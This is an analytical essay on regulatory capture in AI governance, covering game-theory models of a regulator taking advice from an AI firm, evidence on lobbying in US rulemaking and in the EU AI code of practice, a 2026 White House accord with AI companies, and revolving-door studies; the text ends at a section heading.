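After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers disagreed much as people now disagree about AI. McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, describes three camps. One wanted governments to break up large banks and limit what they could sell. Another thought this would be futile or harmful, and wanted at most to end taxpayer bailouts of failed firms. The middle camp wanted to keep the basic structure of finance and give regulators more capacity and powers to monitor it, which is roughly what Congress did in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

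McCarty's later work is less encouraging about the middle course. In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), he models a legislature deciding whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what each policy would do, but the agency can learn this only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As policy becomes more complex, the outcome in the model moves closer to what the firm wants.

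McCarty's model also suggests that a tougher agency may learn less. If the agency and the firm want different things, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. An AI company might hesitate to develop a sensitive test for dangerous abilities if a regulator could adopt the test and use it to block the company's next model. Giving new powers to an agency that has no expertise could therefore leave it with less to learn from. But McCarty assumes that the agency has no other source of knowledge. A government that can hire good testers and obtain AI models for them to test is in a better position, though it would take evidence to show how much better.

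Von Knebel argues that understaffed AI regulators rely more heavily on companies for information, staff and other support. He extends his warning about borrowed expertise to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision and relaxed rules. He also partly blames the Boeing 737 MAX disasters on arrangements that let Boeing certify its own work. If he is right, the American aviation regulator's legal power to ground any airliner was not enough without independent checking. His brief relies on examples like this one, not on measurements of how capacity affects dependence.

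### Advice from an interested party

Economists have studied a simplified version of this problem since 1982. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) examines how much a decision-maker can learn from a better-informed adviser who wants something slightly different. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through a numerical case that is easy to apply to a regulator and an AI firm.

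Suppose an AI system's true safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The firm knows the number and the regulator doesn't. The regulator chooses how permissive to be, and wants its permissiveness to equal the system's safety. The firm wants it to be 0.1 higher, so for a system with a safety of 0.6 it would like 0.7. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the permissiveness chosen and the level it wanted, so large misses count much more than small ones. The firm can say whatever it likes, because lying carries no penalty and the regulator has no way to check. Economists call this "cheap talk".

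The firm can't credibly report the exact number. If the regulator believed the report, the firm would add 0.1 to get what it wanted. If the regulator expected this and subtracted 0.1, the firm would add 0.2. Whatever the regulator subtracted, the firm would add 0.1 more than that, so the regulator can't learn anything from an exact figure.

Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the firm says only whether the system's safety is below or above 0.3. If the regulator hears "below", its best guess is the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3, so it acts at 0.15. If it hears "above", it acts at 0.65, the middle of the range from 0.3 to 1. A firm whose system is exactly at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65, so it doesn't care which message it sends. A firm with a less safe system does better by saying "below", and a firm with a safer one does better by saying "above",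 so neither gains by lying.

If the scale were split at 0.5, the regulator would act at 0.25 or 0.75. A firm with a system at 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would exaggerate. To prevent this, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the gap in interests, or 0.4 here. At most two ranges fit, with lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. With three, even if the lowest had almost no length, the other two would need at least 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale.

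When the regulator guesses the middle of a range, its average squared error is the square of the range's length divided by 12. That is 0.0075 for the lower range, which covers 30% of systems, and about 0.041 for the upper range, which covers the other 70%. The overall average is about 0.031. With no dialogue, the regulator would act at 0.5 every time, and its average squared error would be about 0.083. So even a biased firm is well worth listening to. If the gap were only 0.05, the firm could credibly send three messages and the error would fall to about 0.016, consistent with Sobel and Crawford's finding that talk conveys more information when interests are closer.

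The regulator could do better still by letting the firm decide. Dessein (2002, *Authority and Communication in Organizations*) finds that handing over a decision works better for the decision-maker than listening to advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. In this example, the firm would always set permissiveness 0.1 too high, for a squared error of 0.01. The regulator would avoid the larger errors that come from vague messages, but every remaining error would be in the firm's favour.

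Now suppose the firm wants permissiveness to be 0.3 higher than the regulator does. Deferring to the firm gives an error of 0.09, which is worse than no dialogue. The firm's statements also convey no information, because the upper range would have to be 1.2 longer than the lower one on a scale that is only 1 long. The regulator might as well ignore the firm and set permissiveness at 0.5.

Finally, suppose the regulator runs its own test with a standard error of 0.1, meaning that its results typically miss the true figure by about 0.1 in either direction. If the regulator acts on the results, its average squared error is 0.01, whatever the firm wants.

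| What the regulator does | Average squared error if the firm wants 0.1 more | Average squared error if the firm wants 0.3 more |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Listens to the firm | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Lets the firm decide | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Acts on its own test | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The main argument for capacity is that a regulator with a good test doesn't need to know what the firm wants. Without a test, the regulator can do well only if the firm's interests happen to be close to its own. But if the test had a standard error of 0.3, acting directly on the results would give an error of 0.09, far worse than listening to the friendlier firm.

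Company briefings may also become less informative once a regulator starts testing models itself. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) finds that an adviser may reveal less once the decision-maker has information of her own.

Many decisions about AI are yes or no, such as whether to allow a release. According to *Accept or Reject*, an uninformed decision-maker who takes advice on a yes-or-no question ends up with the same result as if the adviser had decided. The adviser recommends some bad projects along with enough good ones to make approval worthwhile on average, and a more biased adviser gets more bad projects through. So a regulator without its own evidence could have the final say over every release and still approve whatever the firm would have approved.

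Powers matter because regulators can use them to punish lying. Blume and colleagues describe later work in which an adviser who is made worse off by lying may reveal everything if the scale has no upper limit. A legal penalty for misleading a regulator could therefore make private talks more informative, but only if someone has the capacity to detect the lie.

### What the model leaves out

The example includes only the regulator and the firm, but AI can also harm third parties, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help. If the regulator gives those patients too little weight, its own target may already be 0.1 too permissive for the public. Deferring to a firm that wants another 0.1 then makes policy 0.2 too permissive. The squared error for the public is 0.04, four times the 0.01 that the regulator thinks it is.

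Average squared error is also a poor guide to rare catastrophes. It penalizes being too strict as much as being too permissive by the same amount, although a company can recover from a delayed launch more easily than the public can from a disaster. Suppose the firm wants permissiveness to exceed safety by 0.1, and a disaster becomes possible only when the excess is above 0.2. Deferring to the firm then never allows a disaster, while listening to it allows one for 15% of systems, those with safety between 0.3 and 0.45. If a disaster becomes possible above 0.05 instead, deferring allows one for every system and listening allows one for 40%. The better policy depends on this threshold, which nobody knows for advanced AI.

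Most importantly for AI, the regulator in the example knows how far the firm's interests differ from its own, while real officials have to guess. Suppose they think the gap is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, and they keep trusting the two messages. The firm will say "above" for any system with a safety above 0.1. The average error is about 0.071, still slightly better than ignoring the firm, but the fifth of systems with a safety between 0.1 and 0.3 will get the treatment meant for safer ones. If officials instead let the firm decide, the average error will be 0.09 rather than the 0.01 they expect.

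These omissions weaken the case for deference more than the case for testing, although a regulator with a good test can still care too little about third parties or underestimate a catastrophe.

### Political control and neglect

The argument so far assumes that a regulator can use what it learns. A variant of the view holds that the regulator's own government threatens its independent judgement more than industry does. Ministers usually set a public body's budget and choose its head, and they may decide what it can publish. They can underfund it or, as some critics fear at the US centre, suppress its findings. Political pressure can also come from abroad, as in the reported White House request that interrupted the UK institute's access.

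The economists' example shows why good relations with companies can be misleading. Suppose a minister and a firm both want a policy 0.3 more permissive than the system's safety justifies. The firm has no reason to lie to this minister, so it can report the exact safety figure. Dialogue works perfectly, but the policy is still 0.3 too permissive for the public, as if the firm had made the decision itself.

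One answer is to give expert staff more autonomy. Miller and Whitford argue in *Above Politics* that professionalism ties officials to the norms of their profession and, as a side effect, reduces corruption. A government scientist who wants the respect of other scientists may resist pressure from a company or a minister to change a result.

Elected politicians are entitled to decide how much risk the public should accept. A minister who reads an alarming test result and allows the release anyway has overruled the testers without interfering with their judgement. Politicians interfere when they change the result, suppress it or stop the work. Industry pressure and political interference can also combine, since a company that dislikes a testing body can lobby ministers to cut its budget. This is a problem for anyone who proposes more capacity as the remedy, because the politicians who would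 have to fund it are the ones companies lobby.

### Where the three views disagree

Critics of dialogue, its defenders and people who stress powers and capacity disagree on several points that evidence can help to settle:

- *Whether private talks change rules.* Critics expect rules to move toward the companies' position even at strong agencies. Defenders expect them mainly to become better informed. If capacity is what matters, the movement should be largest where agencies are weakest. Researchers can compare drafts and final rules with records of who met whom.
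- *Whether people from industry judge it more gently.* Their decisions in office may show a difference, especially shortly before they move back.
- *Whether experts with legal powers can check a complex industry.* McCarty's model gives reason for doubt, and bank supervisors have years of experience with the problem.
- *Whether a regulator can safely leave some decisions to a company.* The answer depends on how close their interests are, and the record of products that companies approved largely by themselves offers some evidence.
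- *Whether testers without powers avoid unwelcome findings.* Critics expect softened or delayed reports, while defenders expect companies to fix the faults and keep cooperating.
- *Whether outsiders can supply the missing facts.* If they can, a regulator may need less capacity of its own, provided the outsiders don't depend on the same companies.
- *Who stops a finding when someone stops it.* Budgets, appointments and withdrawn reports may show whether the pressure came from a company or from the government.

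## Do private consultations change the rules?

The best evidence on whether private talks change rules comes from the United States, where researchers have compared agencies' published rules with records of who contacted the agencies. The evidence on AI is newer and more limited. The two main cases are a European code of practice for AI developers and a White House agreement with six companies.

### How an American agency makes a rule

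Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency. The agency's staff gather information, publish a proposal for public comment, revise it and issue a final rule, which binds companies as a law would. People who object to the rule can challenge it in court.

Agencies do much of the work on a rule before they propose it. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) traces this partly to the courts. If an agency changes its proposal substantially after receiving comments, it may have to publish a new version and invite comments again, so its staff try to settle the main points before proposing the rule. Donald Elliott, once the top lawyer at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), compared the public stage of rulemaking to Japanese Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that takes place elsewhere.

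The limits on private contact mostly begin when an agency publishes a proposal. After that, officials generally have to avoid private talks about it or put a record of them in the public file. Courts have allowed exceptions. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) described a ruling that let the EPA communicate with outside interests about coal-fired power plants after the comment period had closed.

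Before publishing a proposed regulation, agency officials can usually meet a company, phone it and show it drafts without recording these contacts. One company official told a researcher that the company had spent nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and had given it to EPA before the agency had really started on its own version. The official thought the draft had "a tremendous impact".

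### Who talks to the agency first

Three studies measured these early contacts in different ways. Wagner, Barnes and Peters counted the communications in EPA's files for 90 toxic air pollution rules issued between 1994 and 2009. EPA did not have to record early contacts, but it recorded many of them for these rules.

Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, used the meeting logs of five financial agencies working on the Volcker Rule, the part of the Dodd-Frank Act that restricts banks' bets with their own money. Unusually, the agencies had chosen to publish these logs.

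Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, conducted a phone survey of 133 people who had commented on 19 transport rules before the agencies made a proposal. Asked whether they had also been in touch with officials privately, 49 of the 126 who answered said yes.

| Who made contact | Wagner and colleagues: average informal contacts per rule | Krawiec: contacts with the five agencies | Yackee: share of those with private contact |
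|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 84 | 418 | 31% |
| Government officials and politicians | 9 (states only) | 12 (including the former central banker Paul Volcker) | 39% |
| Public-interest groups and others | 0.7 | 19 | 31% |

Industry's lead in the first two studies is very large. Wagner and colleagues report at least 170 industry contacts for every public-interest contact, although their averages of 84 industry contacts and 0.7 public-interest contacts per rule imply a ratio of about 120 to 1. EPA's formal requests for information added 86 exchanges with industry per rule.

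JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 contacts about the Volcker Rule, nearly as many as everyone outside the industry combined. Krawiec's figures appear to count a group meeting once for each organisation present, which would overstate the number of separate meetings. But access also differed in quality. The chief executive of Goldman Sachs had a meeting to himself with the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission and two of her senior staff, while public-interest groups mostly had to share their meetings.

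Ordinary citizens wrote to the council of regulators studying the Volcker Rule, but 91% of the about 8,000 letters it received were nearly identical copies of a form letter. Most of the other letters from individuals expressed anger at the banks and offered no guidance on how to interpret the rule.

Hedge funds mostly worried about losing the banks' investments and asked for a narrow rule. Krawiec had thought they might give officials a competing view, because they are rivals of banks' trading desks and could have gained from a strict rule.

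Yackee's figures look very different, with business making up less than a third of the people who had private contact. Part of the reason may be that Yackee counted people who had been in touch at least once, so a company that phoned fifty times would count the same as a charity that phoned once. Most of the government contacts came from state transport departments, which federal transport rules often affect directly.

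### Whether the rules moved

Unequal access does not show that anyone got their way, because meeting logs record attempted influence, not actual influence, as Krawiec acknowledges. Regulators held at least 111 meetings with Wall Street groups and only 18 with supporters of reform before finishing the Volcker Rule in 2013, according to The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*. The left-leaning magazine, whose side had far less access, still thought the rule would change banking for the better if regulators enforced it properly, though that is one publication's opinion.

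Wagner and colleagues did compare texts. On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues about each proposed EPA rule, and the agency made 13 changes in response. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule. EPA tended to make more weakening changes when industry sent more comments (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is perfect). It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

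But these changes followed public comments, so they are not direct evidence about private talks. Wagner and colleagues could not make the same comparison for the earlier stage, because companies were often involved before EPA had written a first draft. Their coders could not tell large changes from small ones, and they often disagreed about which changes favoured public-interest groups. Agencies may also find it legally safer to delete a requirement than to add one, since a deletion is less likely to take anyone by surprise.

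Yackee came closest to measuring the effect of private talks. All 19 rules began with an early notice in which the agency asked questions and indicated what it might do, a step that most rules skip. Yackee's team compared this notice with the later proposal, or with the agency's announcement that it was dropping the rule, to see whether the agency had moved towards more or less regulation. They then checked whether each person surveyed had wanted that change. Yackee estimated that people without private contact had a 58% chance of getting the direction they wanted, compared with 82% for those with private contact.

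Private contact was clearly associated with success in this sample, but it may not have caused the success. Suppose 100 people comment, and 68 of them will get what they want regardless of what anyone tells the agency. Officials phone 40 of the 100, mostly people they already agree with, and 33 of those 40 are among the 68. About 82% of those they phoned then get what they want (33 of 40), compared with 58% of the others (35 of 60), even though the calls changed nothing.

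The sample was also smaller than it looks, because everyone who commented on a particular rule faced the same decision, and the study includes only 19 decisions. Yackee's statistics allow for this, but one or two unusual rules could still affect the results.

### When industry is right

A rule may move towards industry's position because industry has the facts right. The Clean Air Act required EPA to base its limits on the cleanest 12% of existing plants in each industry, so the agency had to understand how coke ovens and boat factories worked. One EPA official said the agency asked companies for help early to avoid writing ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". If a factory manager proves that a proposed filter would clog within a week and EPA drops it, the rule looks weaker but protects people just as well.

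The Volcker Rule involved a similar problem. Krawiec and Liu (2015) found in *The Volcker Rule* that much of the lobbying concerned an exemption for "market making", in which a bank buys securities from customers who want to sell and holds them until it finds a buyer. From outside, this can look much like the betting on prices that the rule restricts. A narrow exemption might stop banks from providing a useful service, while a broad one would let them disguise their bets. The banks had a strong interest in a broad exemption, but they also had much of the trading data that regulators needed to decide how broad it should be.

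In Yackee's survey, people who had private contact with officials were 52% more likely than others to give them data and scientific studies, and 62% more likely to suggest wording for the rule. Officials may therefore have responded to better information rather than to access. Yackee thinks some privacy may be useful at the early stage, as long as the public can comment later.

None of the three studies can distinguish good arguments from undue influence, because none independently measures what the right rule would have been. Some states gave EPA permits they had already issued, which showed what pollution controls could achieve in working plants. Researchers could test whether industry won fewer concessions on the rules for which EPA had such permits. If so, some of the concessions industry won on other rules probably resulted from EPA's ignorance. This would also test the view that agency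 capacity decides the outcome. The three studies don't test that view because they don't compare well-informed agencies with poorly informed ones.

Wagner and colleagues found conditions that could make an agency dependent on companies. EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, probably after lawsuits by environmental groups that wanted faster action. They suggest that the hurry may have made EPA rely even more on companies for information. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts reviewed only 8% of these rules.

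### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act states the duties of general-purpose model developers only in broad terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. Developers don't have to sign the code, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a drafting process with nearly 1,000 participants, four working groups and several published drafts. Thirteen independent experts chosen by the AI Office led the drafting, which began in September 2024. This process was far more open than EPA's early work. But in each round the experts also held separate workshops for the developers, which are the part of the process most like informal technical dialogue.

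In April 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl accused the Commission of favouring those developers. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, drew on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. It reported that nearly half of the companies listed for the workshops were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

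Other participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote for the ones they wanted answered. In the meetings they could not unmute themselves and could react only with emojis. Civil society groups had a single workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant recalled being told that only minor changes were still possible.

According to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), a Commission spokesman replied that "No one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone had the same opportunities through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description, in which developers had dedicated workshops in addition to the general meetings. The Commission could reasonably defend the workshops by arguing that the code was mainly for developers to follow. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told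 the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. Microsoft had contracted one of them, Wavestone, to promote its AI assistant in French companies. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl planned to complain to the EU's ombudsman about conflicts of interest. A professor of public management whom the groups consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, so any bias in that work could have affected what the experts saw.

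#### What changed between drafts

The experts published their drafts, so outsiders could see how the text changed. The second draft, in December 2024, required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, among other risks. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, that assessing this risk should be optional. The third draft, in March 2025, made it optional.

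The copyright section moved in the same direction. Under the second draft, developers were to check datasets they obtained from others, and under the third they were to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. A ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

The companies' workshops were at least one of the influences on the text. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that feedback had led to substantial changes, and it lists the workshops as one place where the experts would collect more. But Corporate Europe Observatory concentrates on requests that succeeded. A stronger test would list everything the companies asked for and compare how much of it they got with how much other participants got. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026),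 by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, has the same problem. It traces companies' demands through later proposals to amend the AI Act and other laws.

The companies may also have had a good case. One paper in the German parliament's lobbying register called the proposed rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". On discrimination, the dispute was largely about law, so better technical knowledge would not have settled it. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group CDT, objects to the change. CDT thought the drafters had read the Act narrowly, so that a risk belongs on the compulsory list only if the special capabilities of the most advanced models cause it. That reading would exclude discrimination, because much simpler models can discriminate too. CDT answered that the Act itself mentions harmful bias and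 discrimination as examples of the risks it covers.

Pressure also came from outside the workshops. The US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. EPRS's *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission had turned towards simpler rules and economic competitiveness since the EU adopted the Act. Members of the Parliament, by contrast, urged the responsible commissioner to reject any code that failed to protect society from systemic risks, ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported.

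The companies could also refuse to sign, which gave them an advantage unrelated to their expertise. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. In June 2025 the AI Office planned a workshop on the benefits of signing, according to an internal document seen by Euronews. The drafters may have known exactly what they wanted and still weakened the text so that the companies would sign. In that case, they would have depended on the companies for continued cooperation, rather than for facts or interpretation.

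The final code appeared in July 2025. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thought that developers had won "important concessions" but that the Parliament's side had secured provisions on rights and copyright, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The third draft therefore doesn't reliably show how much the companies gained.

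The companies' requests closely match the later text, which makes the case for influence stronger here than in the American studies. But the case is also weaker in that it rests on a single code, with nothing to compare it with. Nor is it possible to separate the effect of private access from that of legal argument, political pressure or the threat not to sign.

### Informal cooperation with the AI Office

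Private dialogue continued after the code was finished. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission encouraged developers of the most powerful models to cooperate informally with the AI Office while still training them. It expected this to help companies comply with the Act and release their models on time.

The developers' duties took effect the following month, but the Office could not impose fines until August 2026, so it relied heavily on goodwill for the first year. It can now combine informal talks with compulsory powers, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

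Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this cooperation has worked. The talks concern individual models, so they do not produce public drafts to compare. Even with a complete list of meetings, an observer would still need to know what the Office asked a company to change, whether the company agreed, and whether the Office had any evidence of its own. A lack of fines could mean that companies had fixed problems early or that the Office had failed to notice them.

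### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later announcements) signed a two-page accord on the safety of advanced AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

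The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What the companies promised in September | What they agreed to in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on models' capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
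| An internal team to check that the controls work | Form the team by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire an auditor by 31 December |
| Oversight by an independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a committee meeting by 31 January |

The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but they mostly require a company to set something up. A company could meet the first three by hiring an auditor, naming a team and publishing a plan, even if its controls were poor. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

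This dialogue has not shaped a rule so far, because none has been made. Whether it replaced one depends on what the government would have done otherwise. Trump had already resisted calls for new AI safety rules, so the alternative to this accord may have been nothing. To show that the accord replaced a rule, critics would need evidence that officials or members of Congress shelved a specific proposal because of it.

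Private talks can stop a rule before the public sees a draft. Agencies dropped seven of the 19 rules in Yackee's study, and people who had private contact were more likely to get their way on those rules too. Yackee treats this result as only suggestive because it rests on 41 people's answers. It also has the same problem as the main finding, because the agencies may have dropped some rules for good reasons that companies pointed out.

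The accord may also be the first step towards a rule. It says the measures might eventually become law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. If Congress or an agency later took up those standards, the companies would have written much of the first draft before any public proposal existed. They might produce better standards than officials could, because they know the technology and will have tried the controls. But officials would still have to judge whether the standards were strict enough, and none of the four commitments makes a public body responsible for checking this.

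## Do secondments and industry hires change regulators' judgement?

Many of the people best able to judge whether an AI company's safety standards are strict enough work in the industry. Governments hire some of them or bring them in on secondment. Governments also lose staff to industry, often because it pays more.

The "revolving door" between government and industry creates different incentives depending on where someone expects to work next. A secondee from a company may avoid annoying managers she will soon work for again, and she will take what she learns in government back with her. A recruit who has left the company for good has less reason to please it, especially if she has sold her shares, but she may still trust her former colleagues and think as they do. An official who hopes to move into industry has a reason to impress future employers.

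### Officials who later join industry

An official could impress future employers by going easy on them, which economists call the "quid pro quo" or "rent-seeking" hypothesis. Or she could master the rules and win difficult cases, skills that companies pay well for. This "human capital" or "regulatory schooling" hypothesis predicts tougher enforcement.

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Many examiners leave after a few years to join such firms, which pay much better. Examiners who left for a firm had granted it 12.6% to 17.6% more patents than they granted other firms, or 8 to 12 extra patents per 100 applications.

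Hopes of a job seem to explain this pattern better than the innocent possibility that examiners admire firms that send in good applications, and later apply to work there. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within narrow technical groups, so examiners cannot pick the easy ones. Examiners who left were also more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their later employer, where they might have hoped to find work. They favoured firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed did not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents that examiners granted to their later employers received 21–27% fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that weaker inventions were getting through.

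Career hopes are the best available explanation for this pattern. The pattern does not show that anyone made a deal, and Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same numbers.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, seem to have behaved differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms, and in cases involving damages they had won more than their colleagues.

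The difference was clearest for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. A lawyer who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28% more in damages than one who joined a firm at the median, and had been more likely to charge the company's chief executive. There were also some signs of favours, as a few kinds of enforcement were weaker among lawyers who worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

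The study covers only what happens after the SEC files a case, but a lawyer could do a company a bigger favour by preventing one from being filed. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made a similar objection in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before an investigation reached court.

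A later study of the federal workforce suggests that the objection matters. American law restricts what senior officials can do for a year after they leave, including contacting their former agency on official matters, but only if their salary was above a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, found that unusually many employees at 33 agencies earned just under the threshold. They estimate that about half the staff at these agencies respond to the restriction, and give up $6,400 in pay on average to stay below the threshold.

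The SEC was exempt from the restriction until 2013. When the restriction took effect there in 2014, it reduced the outside job prospects of attorneys above the threshold, and those attorneys stepped up their enforcement. This implies that the hope of a job in industry had been holding them back. The two SEC studies may both be right, because lawyers who want to leave could bring fewer cases but fight hard in those they bring.

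Even after charges, though, the evidence is mixed. *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) studied 1,053 federal prosecutors in criminal cases against companies. When the prosecutor later left for private practice, 37% of cases ended leniently, for example with an agreement not to prosecute, compared with 30% for other prosecutors. The gap was clearest when a large law firm was defending the company. Miller and Curry adjusted for the type of case and the prosecutor's background, but they make no claim about cause because offices do not assign cases at random.

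*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators, and found that more staff left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer should have left in those periods. Lucca and colleagues suggest that staff who have learned new rules become more valuable to banks. If so, the danger would be that regulators favour complicated rules rather than weak ones.

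Lucca worked at the New York Fed, one of the regulators in the data. In *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, the three economists warned against treating their findings as conclusive. Totals like these cannot rule out favours by individuals. Suppose 5 of an agency's 100 examiners leave for banks in a year of light enforcement, and 10 leave in a strict year, when banks need people who understand the new demands. Departures would rise with enforcement even if the examiners who left were always the most lenient.

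*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines the reverse move, in which financial firms hire former regulators as executives. In the quarter after a hire, firm-specific swings in the firm's share price fell by about 7.5% of their average. Firms also reduced their debts relative to their size. Hires from agencies that did not regulate the firm were not followed by these changes. The regulator may have been pressing the firm to take fewer risks, in which case the firm might have hired the executive as part of its response.

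Shive and Forster found little sign that regulators treated the firms more gently in the two years before or after the hire. However, they could see only public enforcement, and they concluded that any favours were "not flagrant".

### Why the results differ

Whether the prospect of an industry job changes a regulator's judgement probably depends partly on what employers want and what they can see. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that hardly anyone checks, since busy supervisors mostly approve them automatically. The applicant's law firm sees the examiner's name on every letter, so a generous decision pleases that firm and carries little risk for the examiner.

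An SEC lawyer's cases are public, so a law firm that defends companies against the SEC can learn from a string of large awards that the lawyer is good. The firm gains nothing when the lawyer is lenient with a rival's client. This would explain why the SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms were the toughest. It doesn't explain why federal prosecutors, who do similar work and join similar firms, were more lenient. Miller and Curry suggest that large firms value a prosecutor with a reputation for being reasonable, because so much of their work is negotiating settlements.

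The studies also measure different things. The patent study compares how the same examiner treated different firms, so it can detect favours to one of them. The banking study compares totals for whole states and years, which could easily hide such favours. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that whether the revolving door is desirable can depend on the agency, which fits these results.

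Government testers of AI models resemble patent examiners in that outsiders can rarely check their judgements and a few companies account for much of their work. Those companies are also likely future employers. But an AI company may want to hire someone known for finding serious flaws, and testers can build that reputation if their results are published. If the patent and SEC findings carry over, publishing results would shift testers' incentive from pleasing companies to showing their skill. Nobody has yet measured this effect at an AI testing body.

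### Recruits who have left industry

The best evidence on recruits also comes from the SEC, where accountants review companies' financial statements for errors. Most of these reviewers used to work for one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, which audit most public companies, so a reviewer may have to check statements that her old firm approved.

Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, studied more than 250 SEC accountants and over 19,000 reviews. They checked whether reviewers had caught errors in statements that companies later had to correct. Teams without a reviewer who had come from the company's audit firm caught 32% of these errors, while teams with one caught 16% to 19%, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. The 2024 working paper reported a smaller relative difference of about 30%.

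The reviewers had no job at the old firm to protect and were not reviewing that firm directly. Toynbee suspects the effect is unconscious. It was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade.

Shared training could explain some of it. If an audit firm teaches its staff to look for problems in a certain way, a former employee may overlook the same errors as the firm's auditors. This fits the study's finding that connected reviewers asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong. But they also pushed back less when companies answered their questions, which looks more like deference or trust. This would fit Kwak's argument about bank regulators, that people trust those they see as members of their own group.

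By contrast, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. Their sample was small, at 195 lawyer-case pairings. They also asked whether former law-firm staff were softer in general, whereas Kubic and colleagues asked whether recruits were softer on work connected to their own former employer, where bias is more likely to appear.

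If the SEC result holds more widely, the practical danger lies in which companies former industry staff are assigned to review. A former Deloitte accountant may be an excellent reviewer of companies that KPMG audits. The SEC seems to have recognised this for new staff, since reviewers had only a 3% chance of reviewing a client of their old firm in their first year. That chance rose to 25% in the second year, although the bias lasts for several years.

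### Secondees who will return

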